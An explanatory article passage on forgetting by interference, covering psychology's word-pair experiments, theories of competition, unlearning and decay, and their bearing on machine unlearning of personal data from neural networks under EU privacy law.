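# Forgetting by interference in neural networks, and whether deliberate confusion erases what was learned

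## What it means for a person or a network to forget

In psychology, interference is forgetting caused by other learning, usually of similar material, rather than by the passage of time. Someone who knows a friend by her maiden name and then learns her married name may find after a while that the maiden name no longer comes to mind. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, also lose old answers when they learn new ones. Some researchers now use this effect on purpose. When a person asks the owner of a trained network to remove certain data from it, one approach that takes little computation is to train the network further on wrong or confusing answers until it stops giving the old answer.

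The friend's maiden name may be gone from memory, or it may still be there but out of reach. Psychologists have long disagreed about which is true. The same question is unsettled for the network, where the answer has legal consequences.

### Failing to recall a name

*Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* (Xu, Prat and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages into which psychology textbooks divide the life of a memory. In encoding, an experience forms new connections among nerve cells. In storage, those connections persist, perhaps with changes, for minutes or decades. In retrieval, a cue such as the friend's face brings the name back. A problem at any stage can leave a person unable to recall the name. Xu and colleagues point out that researchers infer forgetting from a failed retrieval, which does not by itself show which stage went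 wrong.

Retrieval is clearly at fault when a person has a name on the tip of the tongue, cannot produce it, and says it without effort an hour later, because the name was in storage all along. *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* (Barry, Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a study of eighty adults looking at famous faces and places, defines the experience as a transient failure of retrieval. A name that never comes back is harder to judge, because it may have vanished or may still be retrievable with a better cue.

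Two explanations of why people forget competed through much of the twentieth century. According to decay theory, which Edward Thorndike put forward in 1914 as a "law of disuse", memories fade with time unless people use them. According to interference theory, which John McGeoch developed from 1932 onwards, other learning causes forgetting. Interference is retroactive when later learning impairs the recall of earlier learning, as when a woman's married name makes her maiden name harder to recall. It is proactive when earlier learning impairs the recall of later learning, as when the maiden name keeps getting in the way of the married one. The example comes from the encyclopedia entry *Interference and Forgetting*.

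If memories simply decay, a person who does nothing after learning something should forget as much as a person who spends the same hours busy, whereas interference predicts that the idle person will forget less. Woodman and Polyn (2026), in *Visual memory*, judge that the evidence goes against decay, partly because people forget less when they sleep after learning. However, *Survival of the Fittest*, a study of competition between memories, notes that newer models still include decay, but as an active process by which the brain clears out obsolete memories rather than passive fading.

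Forgetting caused by interference does not show whether the old memory still exists. Xu and colleagues list interference under both possibilities. New learning might damage the old memory by recruiting the cells and connections that held it, or it might leave the old memory whole and add competing memories that are retrieved instead whenever the cue appears. They lean towards damage in storage, based on brain scans of 33 volunteers whose speed of forgetting they had measured. *Interference and Forgetting* leans towards the view that the old memory survives. It suggests that the brain inhibits out-of-date information, which remains recognisable and quick to relearn, whereas a computer overwrites an old item and destroys it.

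### Where a network keeps what it has learned

That contrast between brains and computers does not hold for neural networks, even though they run on computers. A file sits in a known place on a disk, where a program can overwrite it, but a network has no file for each thing it has learned.

A network that names people from photographs receives each photograph as a long list of numbers, which record the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. It passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Large networks have billions of weights. The last layer produces a score for each name the network can give, and the network outputs the name with the highest score.

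A network's representation of a photograph is the pattern of activity in the layers before its answer. Two pictures of the same woman, one in sunlight and one indoors, may have little in common pixel by pixel, but a well-trained network represents them similarly. The last layer only has to attach a name to those similar representations. So a network could in principle stop giving the woman's name while keeping nearly everything that lets it tell her face from others.

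The weights start out as random numbers, so the network's first answers are guesses. To train it, engineers supply photographs, each with a label giving the correct name. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's scores are from the label. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves all the weights a little in those directions, and goes on to the next photographs. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the program usually runs through the whole collection several times. A language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, learns in much the same way, but it predicts the next word of a text instead of the name.

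Each photograph therefore changes many weights, which many other photographs also change. The French data protection authority, CNIL, calls the contribution of each piece of data "diffuse" in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) and adds that methods for tracing it are still being researched. Some simpler kinds of model, however, explicitly store certain training samples, and some chatbots look things up in a separate database, from which an engineer can delete an entry in the ordinary way. Human long-term memory looks more like the network. Woodman and Polyn describe it as spread over the connections of many neurons, which is why the death of a single cell does not erase the memory of a grandmother's face.

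Even if an engineer recorded each nudge, it would be hard to later subtract the ones that came from a given sample, mainly because each update in training depends on all the updates before it. Shrishak (2025) points this out in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a study for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. To illustrate, suppose a single weight starts at 0 and each sample moves it halfway towards the value that would suit that sample best.

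- Sample A would be best served by 8, so the weight moves from 0 to 4.
- Sample B would be best served by 2, so the weight moves from 4 to 3.

A raised the weight by 4, and subtracting that step from the final value of 3 leaves −1. But a network trained only on B would have moved from 0 to 1. The results differ because A also changed the step that B caused. B lowered the weight by 1 after A, but would have raised it by 1 without A. In real training, this effect compounds over a very large number of steps. Shrishak lists a method that stores the updates and undoes them, but classes it as approximate, and it needs a lot of storage.

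The training program also draws and orders the samples at random, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. As a result, nobody can find the trace of one sample by comparing only two networks.

Nobody can tell what a network has retained just from a list of its training data. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, a survey of correction and erasure in machine learning, point out that a network may fail to memorise a particular sample, and may also produce statements about a person that appear nowhere in its training data. But networks do memorise some personal data, and have reproduced it word for word. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, a newspaper article on whether a large model forgets when its user deletes a chat, quotes Shi Zenglin, a professor at Hefei University of Technology, on the example of a birthday. If a model has learned in training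 to connect a person with a date, that connection is stored in its parameters (weights). Deleting the chat removes the record of the conversation but doesn't change the weights, so the model may give the same date in a new conversation.

### Why anyone wants a network to forget

Engineers often treat forgetting as a fault. In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old task when it learns a new one. Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller (2024), in *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond*, distinguish this from selective forgetting, which is desired, and give privacy law as one reason for it.

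Under Article 17 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a person can require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay" if, for instance, the organisation no longer needs the data or the person withdraws the consent it relied on. The right has exceptions, including freedom of expression and some scientific research. To examine how well the right works, 32 supervisory authorities questioned organisations of all kinds during 2025 and received answers from 764 (EDPB, 2026).

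CNIL holds that these rights apply to the model itself when someone can extract personal data from it. In one of its examples, a man discovers that a model for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of his own claim when asked certain questions. CNIL expects the company in principle to offer him a solution. A chatbot may also describe a living person as dead or an innocent one as a criminal, and Article 16 of the same regulation gives people a right to have such false data corrected. Shrishak treats correction as erasing the old data and then learning new data. On this view, a woman who wants a model to stop using her maiden name is asking for it to forget that name and learn her current one.

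Other reasons for making a network forget have nothing to do with privacy. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) mentions training data that turns out to contain copyrighted works, unlawfully collected material or poisoned data, meaning samples planted to corrupt the network.

The general name for the remedy is machine unlearning, which means changing a trained network so that chosen training data no longer influence it. (In psychology, "unlearning" means the weakening of an old association while a person learns a new one.) The chosen data are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data are the retain set, as defined in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026). The standard of comparison is the retrained model, a network trained from scratch on only the retain set, so it cannot contain anything from the forget set.

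This standard has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose the forget set is twenty photographs of cats, out of thousands. A retrained model will still call most of the twenty cats, having learned about cats from the others. Successful unlearning should therefore leave a network about as accurate on the forget set as on photographs it has never seen, which is the target in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*. A network that gets all twenty wrong has overshot. It is a different matter if the forget set holds every photograph of one woman, since the retrained model would then have no way of knowing her name. (Stricter definitions of removal compare more than accuracy.)

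The retain set matters too, because damaging a network is an easy way to make it forget. Shi's team treated a model with an existing unlearning method and asked it which city a certain person lived in. According to 王, the model just repeated one word, and it gave the same word when the team asked about the colour of someone's hair in a picture. This model would have scored very well on a test that counted only leaked secrets.

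If the retrained model is the standard, the simplest way to meet it is to retrain. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls this exact but often impractical, since every new request would require another full training run. Shrishak finds that it works well for small models but becomes very expensive for large ones. It also requires the developer to still have the original data. An organisation can save money by collecting requests and retraining periodically, but CNIL gives it one month to respond, or three if the case is complex. Until the next retraining, it can filter the output, which blocks the answer but leaves the data in the model.

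Sources disagree about how far cost excuses an organisation from erasing personal data. CNIL gives the example of a public figure who asks for erasure from a large language model, and says the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. Grasshoff and colleagues contrast this with an argument by Juliussen and co-authors that Article 17 entitles people to demand full retraining, because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. On either view, developers have good reason to look for a method that is cheaper than retraining and more thorough than a filter.

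Shrishak's survey includes "intentional misclassification" among the candidates. The owner of the network trains it to label the samples in question wrongly. This takes little computation and requires only the trained network and those samples, not the rest of the training data. Related methods assign labels at random, or train on noise and then repair the damage with data from the retain set. The term *deliberate confusion* covers any further training on wrong labels, similar alternatives or noise that aims to make a network lose an answer it has learned. It resembles what happened to the maiden name, where a new answer became attached to the same face.

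Shrishak classes these methods as approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the model to reduce the likely influence of the data rather than deleting the data. Grasshoff and colleagues likewise speak of suppressing that influence. These descriptions apply to the whole category, so finding out how much a given method leaves behind requires measurements on particular networks, and a network's answers alone are not enough. Shi notes that his own team's method, which trains a model to reply "I don't know", may only teach the model to refuse. Similarly, a network that gives the wrong name for a photograph after deliberate confusion may have lost what it learned from that photograph, or it may have learned to attach a different name to a representation that has hardly changed. In the second case, somebody with access to the weights might be able to recover the old name.

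## How new learning makes people forget old learning

Most of what psychologists know about interference comes from experiments in which people memorise pairs of words. Psychologists have been revising or replacing their explanations of the results for over a century. Researchers have also used this design to test neural networks.

### The word-pair experiment

*The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) uses the word pair house–rent as an example. A participant studies a list of such pairs, then a second list in which the same first words have new partners, such as house–lease. The experimenter then shows the cue, "house", and asks for the response from the first list, "rent". In the usual shorthand, the participant learned A-B and then A-D, and the test asks for B.

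People would forget part of the first list anyway, so the experiment needs a comparison. Control participants learn A-B and then C-D, a second list in which both words of every pair are new. They spend as much time and effort as the others, but their second list shares no cues with the first. If the control participants recall more B words than the others, the shared cues explain the difference, which measures retroactive interference. Many experimenters now put both kinds of pair in the same list, so each participant serves as their own control. To measure proactive interference, the experimenter asks for D instead of B.

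The standard control, in which people learn a C-D list after A-B, isolates the effect of sharing a cue, so it misses any harm that later learning does even without a shared cue. McGovern found in 1964 that people who learned a C-D list recalled A-B worse than people who learned no second list, according to MacLeod's *Interference theory*, a history of the field.

### Consolidation and disuse

Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker, who named retroactive interference in 1900, had participants study a list of paired nonsense syllables. Some participants then studied a second list or described three landscape paintings, while others had nothing to do. Those given a task remembered less of the first list.

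Timing also seemed to matter. *A Historical Review of Diachrony and Semantic Dimensions of Trace in Neurosciences* reports that people remembered 48% of the syllables when six minutes separated the two lists, compared with 28% when the second list followed at once. These figures may come from only one person. The review describes two groups of participants, but *The Role of Consolidation in Interference-Based Forgetting* (Quevedo Pütter, 2024) describes a single participant who repeated the task many times, with a gap of either six minutes or 17 seconds.

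Müller and Pilzecker concluded that brain activity continues after learning and gradually stabilizes the memory, a process they called consolidation. A second task can disrupt consolidation, especially if it is demanding and comes soon after the first.

*Interference and Forgetting* lists three problems that later findings posed for the consolidation theory. First, new learning still causes a lot of forgetting long after consolidation should have finished. Second, making an unrelated second task more intense adds little or nothing to the forgetting, while making the task more similar to the first adds a good deal. Third, the theory can't explain proactive interference, since a list learned yesterday cannot interrupt the consolidation of a list learned today.

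In a 1920 experiment by Robinson, which MacLeod describes, people forgot more when the new material was similar to the old. Fifteen people studied four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spent three minutes on another task. Compared with reading prose, only studying more four-digit numbers made recall considerably worse. Multiplying four-digit numbers, studying consonants and studying poetry all did little harm.

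Thorndike's decay theory, the law of disuse, gives similarity no role in forgetting. John McGeoch attacked the theory in 1932, objecting first on logical grounds that time is not a cause. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, compares forgetting to ageing, in which something that happens during the years, rather than time itself, wears out the body.

McGeoch also had experimental evidence. In 1924 Jenkins and Dallenbach had two students live in the laboratory, learn lists of nonsense syllables and take tests after various periods of sleep or waking. The students forgot much less when they slept. In 1931 McGeoch and McDonald had people learn a list of adjectives and then spend the same length of time on different tasks, as Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*. Those who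 learned synonyms of the adjectives forgot the most. According to Quevedo Pütter, antonyms caused the next most forgetting, followed by unrelated adjectives, nonsense syllables, numbers and unrelated reading.

### Competition for the same cue

McGeoch explained forgetting by response competition. A person can learn several responses to the same cue, and when they try to recall one, another may come up and block it. He added that a cue works less well when the person is tested in different surroundings from those in which they learned, so they can forget even without a rival response.

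Later theorists turned competition into arithmetic. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, describe a simple version, the ratio rule. The chance of recalling a response is the strength of its link to the cue, divided by the summed strengths of all the responses linked to that cue:

chance of recalling B = strength of B ÷ (strength of B + strength of D + any others)

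To illustrate, suppose "rent" is the only response a person has to "house", with a strength of 1.

- Before the second list, the chance of recalling "rent" is 1 ÷ 1 = 1.
- The person then learns "lease" to a strength of 3. The chance of recalling "rent" is now 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25.

The person has apparently forgotten "rent" three times out of four, yet its link to "house" is exactly as strong as before. If "lease" somehow vanished, "rent" would return in full without any relearning. (Real people bring other associations to a word like "house", so their chances never start at 1.)

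Four responses of equal strength would also have a chance of 0.25 each, so a strong rival is not necessary. The more responses a cue has, the worse it works for any one of them, which psychologists call the cue-overload principle. MacLeod describes a related result from 1974, when John Anderson taught participants sentences that placed people in locations. The more sentences a person or location appeared in, the longer participants took to confirm that they had learned a particular one.

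A category can also be an overloaded cue. In experiments that began with Wickens, Born and Allen in 1963, people typically try to remember three items, such as fruits, for a few seconds while a distracting task stops them from rehearsing. Their recall gets worse over three rounds of fruits. If the fourth round consists of animals, their recall improves sharply, because the new category does not cue the earlier fruits.

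This explains much of the effect of similarity. An identical cue calls up both the old response and the new one. A similar cue does so less, and an unrelated one hardly at all. The cue as the learner perceives it is what matters, and that includes the setting. Bilodeau and Schlosberg showed this in 1951 by having people learn two lists either in the same room or in two very different rooms. Those who changed rooms recalled the first list better.

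When Barnes and Underwood made the new response close in meaning to the old one, Cox and colleagues note, people recalled the old response better than those in the control condition did. Most reported linking the cue and both responses, so the new response presumably led them back to the old one. In McGeoch and McDonald's experiment, synonyms impaired recall, perhaps because participants had to recall a list of single words, with no cue to show which synonym belonged where.

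### Unlearning as a second factor

If competition alone causes the forgetting, a person who fails to produce "rent" should tend to say "lease" instead, and more training on "lease" should make this error more common. In the example above, the chance of producing "lease" is 0.75. Training "lease" to a strength of 9 would raise that chance to 0.9 and lower the chance of producing "rent" to 0.1.

Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin tested this in 1940. Their participants learned one list, practised a second list for a varying number of trials, and then relearned the first. More practice on the second list caused more forgetting of the first, as expected. But after a lot of practice on the second list, participants produced fewer of its words by mistake, and these intrusions accounted for only a small part of the forgetting. Melton and Irwin concluded that competition was not the only cause, and they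 called the other cause "Factor X".

They proposed that it was unlearning. While a person learns house–lease, "rent" keeps coming to mind, aloud or silently. That answer is now wrong and earns no reward, so its link to "house" weakens, much as a rat stops pressing a bar that no longer delivers food, which psychologists call extinction. In the ratio rule, unlearning lowers the strength of B, whereas competition only raises the total it is divided by.

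The drop in intrusions does not prove this, though. Underwood was concerned in 1945 with a different question, how people tell which list a word came from. Someone who knows the second list very well presumably also knows that "lease" belongs to it, and so may withhold it when asked for the first list. "Lease" could still be blocking "rent" without appearing as an error.

In 1954 Briggs showed people the cue at intervals during second-list training and asked for whichever response came to mind first. They gave the old response less and less often. This did not show that they had forgotten it, because a person who can give only one answer will give the stronger one, even if the other is still available. So in 1959 Barnes and Underwood asked for both responses. Delprato explains that such a test, which has no time pressure, minimises confusion between the lists and the temporary dominance of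 a wrong response. As training on the second list went on, people recalled more of the new responses and fewer of the old ones.

Many psychologists took this as proof of unlearning, but Barnes and Underwood themselves likened the process to extinction, in which the tendency to respond declines but the response stays in memory. Even this weaker claim may be too strong, because a computer model of recall that Mensink and Raaijmakers built in 1988 reproduced the same pattern. According to MacLeod, the old responses became harder to recall in the model because practice strengthened the links to the new ones. Asking for both responses may therefore reduce competition without removing it.

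In 1968, Postman and colleagues proposed that people suppress the whole first list rather than its separate links. On this view, a learner who now needs only second-list words shuts out all the first-list words, and the suppression lasts for a while afterwards. This could explain why even a C-D list harms memory of the first list. *Interference and Forgetting* accepts both whole-list suppression and the weakening of particular links, with the balance depending on how the two lists relate.

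Reviewers disagree about whether the evidence supports unlearning. Wixted says that psychologists no longer accept the theory, and cites Slamecka's 1966 experiments, in which people did not unlearn old associations while learning new ones. MacLeod finds substantial evidence for unlearning, perhaps in the form of extinction. Competition is much better established in both the experiments and the computer models.

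### Old answers that come back

A rat that has stopped pressing the bar will often start again after a rest, without any new reward. This is called spontaneous recovery. If unlearning resembles extinction, old responses should also return with time, which seems an odd prediction for a theory of forgetting.

In 1948, Underwood found that people who had learned two lists recalled the second better than the first after five hours. After two days they recalled both equally well, because they had forgotten part of the second list and none of the first. Koppenaal later tested people at seven intervals, from one minute to one week. They recalled the second list better at delays shorter than 24 hours, but not at longer ones.

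These results show that old responses gain relative to new ones, but not that they grow stronger. Under the ratio rule, if "lease" fades from a strength of 3 to 1, the chance of recalling "rent" rises from 0.25 to 0.5 even if "rent" keeps the same strength. Baddeley explained the pattern by decay alone. The older list has already lost most of what it will lose, while the newer list is still fading fast, so the two converge. *Interference and Forgetting* adds that the old responses improve in absolute terms only if they do not compete with still older ones, which are also recovering.

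Cox and colleagues confirmed the basic pattern using pairs such as knee–bone and knee–bend. They found retroactive interference on an immediate test but not on a test a day later. After the delay, participants more often gave first-list words by mistake when recalling the second list. Cox and colleagues also asked some groups to say, during the second list, when a cue's partner had changed and to recall the old partner. A day later, these participants recalled the old words better than the control words. So learning a new answer need not harm memory of the old one if the learner recalls the old one along the way.

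As old responses return, they should also increasingly interfere with new ones. Bergström had studied this effect, called proactive interference, in the 1890s by having people sort 80 cards into piles and then sort them again with the piles in new places. The second sort took much longer, and people kept reverting to the first arrangement. He attributed this to "the interference of still persisting associations". But most psychologists focused on retroactive interference until 1957, when Underwood questioned the usual assumption that people forget a laboratory task because of what they learn in the days after it.

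According to Wixted, Underwood started from a puzzle in the published results. People who had learned a list until they could recite it perfectly forgot about 20% of it within a day in some studies and nearly 80% in others, although the materials and participants were much alike. Almost all of the variation depended on how many lists the participants had learned before, and those who had learned many forgot far more. Underwood concluded that psychologists had greatly overestimated normal forgetting ever since Hermann Ebbinghaus, who based his 1885 forgetting curve on huge numbers of lists he had memorised himself.

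He also suggested that even the remaining 20% came mostly from earlier learning outside the laboratory. This has held up less well. If earlier learning causes most forgetting, it is hard to explain why sleep after learning helps so much. In 1967 Ekstrand had people learn A-B and then A-D before eight hours of either sleep or waking. Sleep improved recall of both lists. If B were the main obstacle to recalling D, remembering B better should have made D harder to recall. Underwood and Ekstrand also found no proactive interference when people spread the earlier learning over four days instead of doing it all in one session. Most learning outside the laboratory is spread out, so proactive interference may matter less there than experiments with lists suggest.

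### Forgetting caused by remembering

So far, the rival memory has come from learning something new. Anderson and colleagues showed that recalling one thing can also make people forget another that they learned at the same time.

In one experiment, 36 students studied eight categories of six words each, in pairs such as fruit–orange and fruit–banana. They then practised recalling half the words from half the categories, three times each, using hints such as "fruit – or__". After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, they had to recall every word from every category. They remembered 73.6% of the practised words and 48.4% of the words in categories they had not practised. Of the unpractised words in practised categories, such as "banana", they remembered only 37.5%, a loss called retrieval-induced forgetting.

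One explanation is blocking. Practice strengthens "orange", so the cue "fruit" now tends to bring up "orange" instead of "banana", as in the ratio rule. The other is inhibition. When a person searches for "orange", "banana" also comes to mind, and the brain suppresses it so that it doesn't interfere. Blocking leaves the memory of "banana" as strong as it was, whereas inhibition weakens it, at least for a time.

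To tell these apart, Anderson and colleagues compared categories of typical members, such as oranges among fruits, with categories of less typical ones, such as hickories among trees. Practice should add proportionally more to a weak link than to a strong one. Under the ratio rule, the less typical categories should then show the larger proportional loss, or at least an equal one. The percentages of words recalled were as follows:

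| Category members | Practised words | Unpractised words in the same categories | Words in categories without practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 81.0 | 40.3 | 56.0 |
| Less typical | 66.2 | 34.7 | 41.0 |

The typical words lost 28% of their normal recall and the less typical ones only about 15%, the opposite of what the ratio rule predicts. This makes sense if the brain suppresses words that come to mind when they aren't wanted, because "banana" is much more likely to do that than "hickory".

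On the final test, students tended to write down the practised words first, and this alone might have blocked their recall of the others. The researchers therefore controlled the order of recall in a second experiment by giving the first two letters of each word, and the loss remained.

Other experiments count against a simple ratio rule. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment by DaPolito in which people saw the first pair for a cue either once or three times. The extra viewings raised recall of the first response from 49% to 82%. Under the ratio rule, recall of the second response should have dropped, but it went from 30% to 32%.

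How much people forget may depend on how they practise the new learning. In *Revisiting an old issue*, people forgot as much of the first list when they had learned the second list poorly as when they had learned it well, once the amount of retrieval practice was held constant. In *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, each round of second-list training did further harm, but participants had to try to produce the new response every time. Both findings suggest that retrieving a new answer harms the old one more than merely having a strong new answer does, which is easier to explain by inhibition than by blocking.

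But the dispute continues. Kliegl and Bäuml consider the basic result compatible with blocking. MacLeod, who argued against inhibition with colleagues in 2003, grants that considerable evidence supports it but notes that critics still find that evidence inconclusive.

### Consolidation and decay reconsidered

Both theories that McGeoch displaced have since returned in new forms. Wixted argues that experiments with shared cues explain forgetting in the laboratory better than forgetting in everyday life, where most of what people do after learning something has little to do with what they learned. In his view, any mental activity that forms new memories can disrupt recent ones before they consolidate. This would explain why sleep helps memory and why people remember a list better if they drink alcohol after learning it, since alcohol hinders the formation of new memories.

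Some recent evidence supports him. *The role of sleep for memory consolidation* describes an experiment by Ellenbogen and colleagues in which participants learned word pairs such as blanket–village, then spent the next 12 hours either asleep overnight or awake during the day. Half of the participants then learned new partners for the same cues before the test. Sleep helped these people more than it helped those who learned nothing further. This suggests that sleep does more than keep new experiences away, because it also made the old pairs more resistant to later learning.

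The timing effect that Müller and Pilzecker reported is less clear. In *When Learning Disturbs Memory*, people who learned German–Japanese word pairs lost up to 20% when they studied another set within 12 minutes. For about 40%, the harm was greatest in the first three minutes, as consolidation theory would suggest, but for about a quarter it was greatest after six to twelve. Quevedo Pütter used statistical models to estimate whether such effects arise in storage or in retrieval. Delaying the second task and alcohol both improved retrieval but not storage. Waking rest after learning improved storage, but so did using social media.

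Decay is harder to test, because nobody can stop all of a person's other mental activity while time passes. In *Decay happens*, Hardt, Nader and Nadel respond to McGeoch's objection that time itself does not cause forgetting by proposing something that does. They argue that the brain actively removes memories, mostly during sleep, because it records far more each day than it will need.

The hippocampus, a part of the brain that links the elements of an experience to the place where it happened, gives even very similar experiences patterns of activity that hardly overlap. Hardt and colleagues argue that memories there should therefore barely interfere with each other, so something else must explain why people lose them. They suggest that the cause is the gradual removal of certain receptors from the connections between nerve cells. Learning strengthens a connection partly by adding these receptors,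 so removing them would undo the change.

They also point out that interference has little effect in some experiments. In one, healthy people recalled 62% of a story immediately, 50% after an hour of other activity, and 57% after an hour without it. The activity therefore accounted for seven points of the twelve-point drop, and the other five were lost even without it. Interference reduced recall of a list of words much more, from 41% to 19% after only ten minutes of demanding tasks.

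Some evidence from animals suggests that brains may actively remove memories. Rats kept a spatial memory when researchers used a drug to block their NMDA receptors for five days. Hardt and colleagues think the drug stopped the brain from removing the memory, but it also stops new learning, so interference theory explains the result equally well. The evidence from fruit flies is clearer. Mutant flies without one dopamine receptor did not forget their weaker long-term memories, which suggests that normal flies forget through a dedicated mechanism. When Hardt and colleagues wrote, researchers did not know whether mammals have the same mechanism.

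Decay might explain why old answers come back. When an animal learns that a tone no longer signals a shock, it stops reacting to the tone, but its original fear memory survives. Hardt and colleagues suggest that the newer memory, that the tone is safe, may decay first, so the fear returns. They proposed testing this by artificially preserving the newer memory, which should keep the fear from coming back.

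## Whether interference destroys a memory or blocks its recall

If an animal's fear returns after extinction, or a person can again recall a first-list word after two days, the memory must have survived. Most forgotten material does not return by itself, so researchers have looked for it by giving people better cues, timing how fast they relearn it, removing the rival answer from the test and, in mice, switching on the brain cells that were active during learning.

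### Available and accessible memories

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished between available and accessible memories, a distinction psychologists still use. A memory is available if it is still in storage, and accessible if it can be retrieved with the present cue. A name on the tip of the tongue is available but temporarily inaccessible.

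They tested 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each student heard one list of 12, 24 or 48 words on tape. A category name came before every one, two or four words, as in "crimes—treason, theft", and the students knew they had to remember only the words. Half of each class wrote down the words they could remember on blank numbered lines, while the other half had sheets that listed the category names. Both halves had heard the same tape in the same room, so any difference in their recall had to arise during the test.

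The category names helped most when the list had many categories. With 48 words from 48 categories, students who had the names recalled about 35 words, and students without them recalled about 16. With 12 words from only three categories, which are easy to remember without help, the difference was too small to be reliable.

A student who sees "crimes" might simply guess "theft". Tulving and Pearlstone checked for such guessing on a list of 24 words in six categories, where category names helped relatively little. Students given the names wrote down an average of 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than students without them. Based on how often people name such words when they hear only the category, guessing should have made 0.16 of those extra words correct. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words.

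The names worked by reminding students of whole categories. Once students remembered anything from a category, they recalled on average 2.32 of its words, with or without the name in front of them. (This figure leaves out the lists with one word per category.)

Many of the words that students failed to recall unaided were therefore still in storage. Some may not have been, since even students given the category names missed about a quarter of the 48 words. Tulving and Pearlstone allow that some words may have decayed or been erased by other words, but think stronger cues might have recovered more.

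Some cues make recall worse. In *Retrieval as a Self-limiting Process*, Bjork, Bjork and Caughey describe experiments from the late 1960s in which Norman Slamecka gave people part of a list to help them recall the rest. They recalled slightly less of the rest than people who had no help. Henry Roediger later explained that a category name gives access to a group of words that the person might have missed altogether, whereas words from the group compete with the other words in it. So when a cue fails to bring out a memory, the cue itself may be part of the reason.

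### Words lost to later lists

Tulving and Pearlstone's students heard only one experimental list, so the results give little evidence about retroactive interference. In 1971 Tulving and Joseph Psotka tested whether category names also help people recall words they had forgotten because they studied more lists. If the later lists had destroyed the memory of the words, the names should have helped little. Tulving and Psotka concluded that the words were still stored and that the later lists had only made them hard to retrieve.

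Bäuml (1996), in *A Markov model for measuring storage loss and retrieval failure*, agrees with them about some lists but not others. He ran three experiments with fifty students each. Each student studied one to five lists of 25 words, most of them in pairs such as apple–pear, then tried to recall the words from every list. Bäuml analysed their recall of the first list.

Bäuml looked at whether students recalled both words of a pair, only one, or neither. A student who has stored apple–pear as a unit should recall both words in a row, or neither if he or she cannot retrieve the unit. If the unit has broken up, which Bäuml calls "storage loss", the student may recall one word without the other. The table gives the percentage of first-list pairs with each outcome, for students who studied no further lists and for students who studied four. It omits the few pairs that students recalled in full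 but not in a row.

| Material | Both words in a row (no later lists → four) | Only one word | Neither word |
|---|---|---|---|
| New categories in each list | 69 → 39 | 5 → 6 | 24 → 52 |
| New rhymes in each list | 46 → 14 | 18 → 11 | 31 → 73 |
| Same categories in every list | 74 → 21 | 5 → 27 | 16 → 51 |

Students mostly forgot both words of a pair when each list had its own categories or rhymes. They forgot only one word of a pair about five times as often when every list used the same ten categories, so that each later list included, for example, two more fruits.

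Bäuml used a model to estimate rates from these patterns. When every list used the same categories, he estimated that each further list broke up 27% of the pairs that were still intact and made none inaccessible. Four further lists should therefore reduce the share of pairs recalled in a row from 74% to 0.74 × 0.73⁴, or 21%, which is the share he observed. When each list used new categories, he estimated that each further list made 12% of the pairs inaccessible and broke up none.

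Taken at face value, this means that unrelated later learning blocks recall, while similar later learning damages the memory itself. But the damage may be less than "storage loss" suggests. In Bäuml's model, the bond between two words disappears, but the words themselves may remain. He also inferred the loss from recall without cues. By the fifth list, "fruit" was a cue for ten different words. A student who thought of fruit could easily produce "apple" and then a fruit from a later list instead of "pear", even if the bond between "apple" and "pear" was as strong as ever. Giving students the word "apple" and asking for its partner would have helped to show whether the bond had weakened.

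### Faster relearning

A memory that no cue retrieves may still make relearning easier. The time or practice saved this way is called savings, and Ebbinghaus's 1885 forgetting curve plots savings. For example, someone who needed ten rounds of study to learn a list and six to relearn it has saved four rounds, or 40%.

The four rounds need not all come from memory of the list, because the learner has also practised memorising and become familiar with the words. To test whether the link between "house" and "rent" survives, an experimenter could have the learner relearn some forgotten pairs unchanged and learn others made by re-pairing the old words. Practice and familiarity help equally with both, so if the learner masters the unchanged pairs sooner, something specific to the old pairs must have survived.

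That something may be less than the full answer. A vague idea that the partner of "house" had to do with money would also speed up relearning. Nor does relearning at normal speed prove that the old link has gone. A person who has learned house–lease in the meantime suffers proactive interference when relearning house–rent, and this may cancel out the savings. (Relearning tests on neural networks need an equally careful comparison.)

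### False details about a witnessed event

In word-pair experiments, each answer is correct for its own list. Misinformation experiments are closer to deliberately confusing a network, because people first see something and then receive a similar but false detail about it.

Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed slides of a car accident involving a pedestrian to 1,242 people over five experiments and a pilot study. They then gave people information that was misleading, irrelevant or consistent with the slides. In the misleading case, someone who had seen a stop sign might read about a yield sign. Misled people answered less accurately on both two-choice and yes-or-no questions. According to an online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, Wiechert and colleagues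 successfully repeated the experiment in 2025.

One explanation is that the yield sign overwrote the stop sign in memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza rejected this in 1985. Their argument is easier to follow with another example from this research, in which people see a hammer and later read that it was a screwdriver. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) list three ways in which someone could then report a screwdriver without having lost any memory of a hammer:

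- They never noticed the hammer, but remember reading about the screwdriver.
- They remember both tools and trust the text more than their own memory.
- They remember neither tool and guess.

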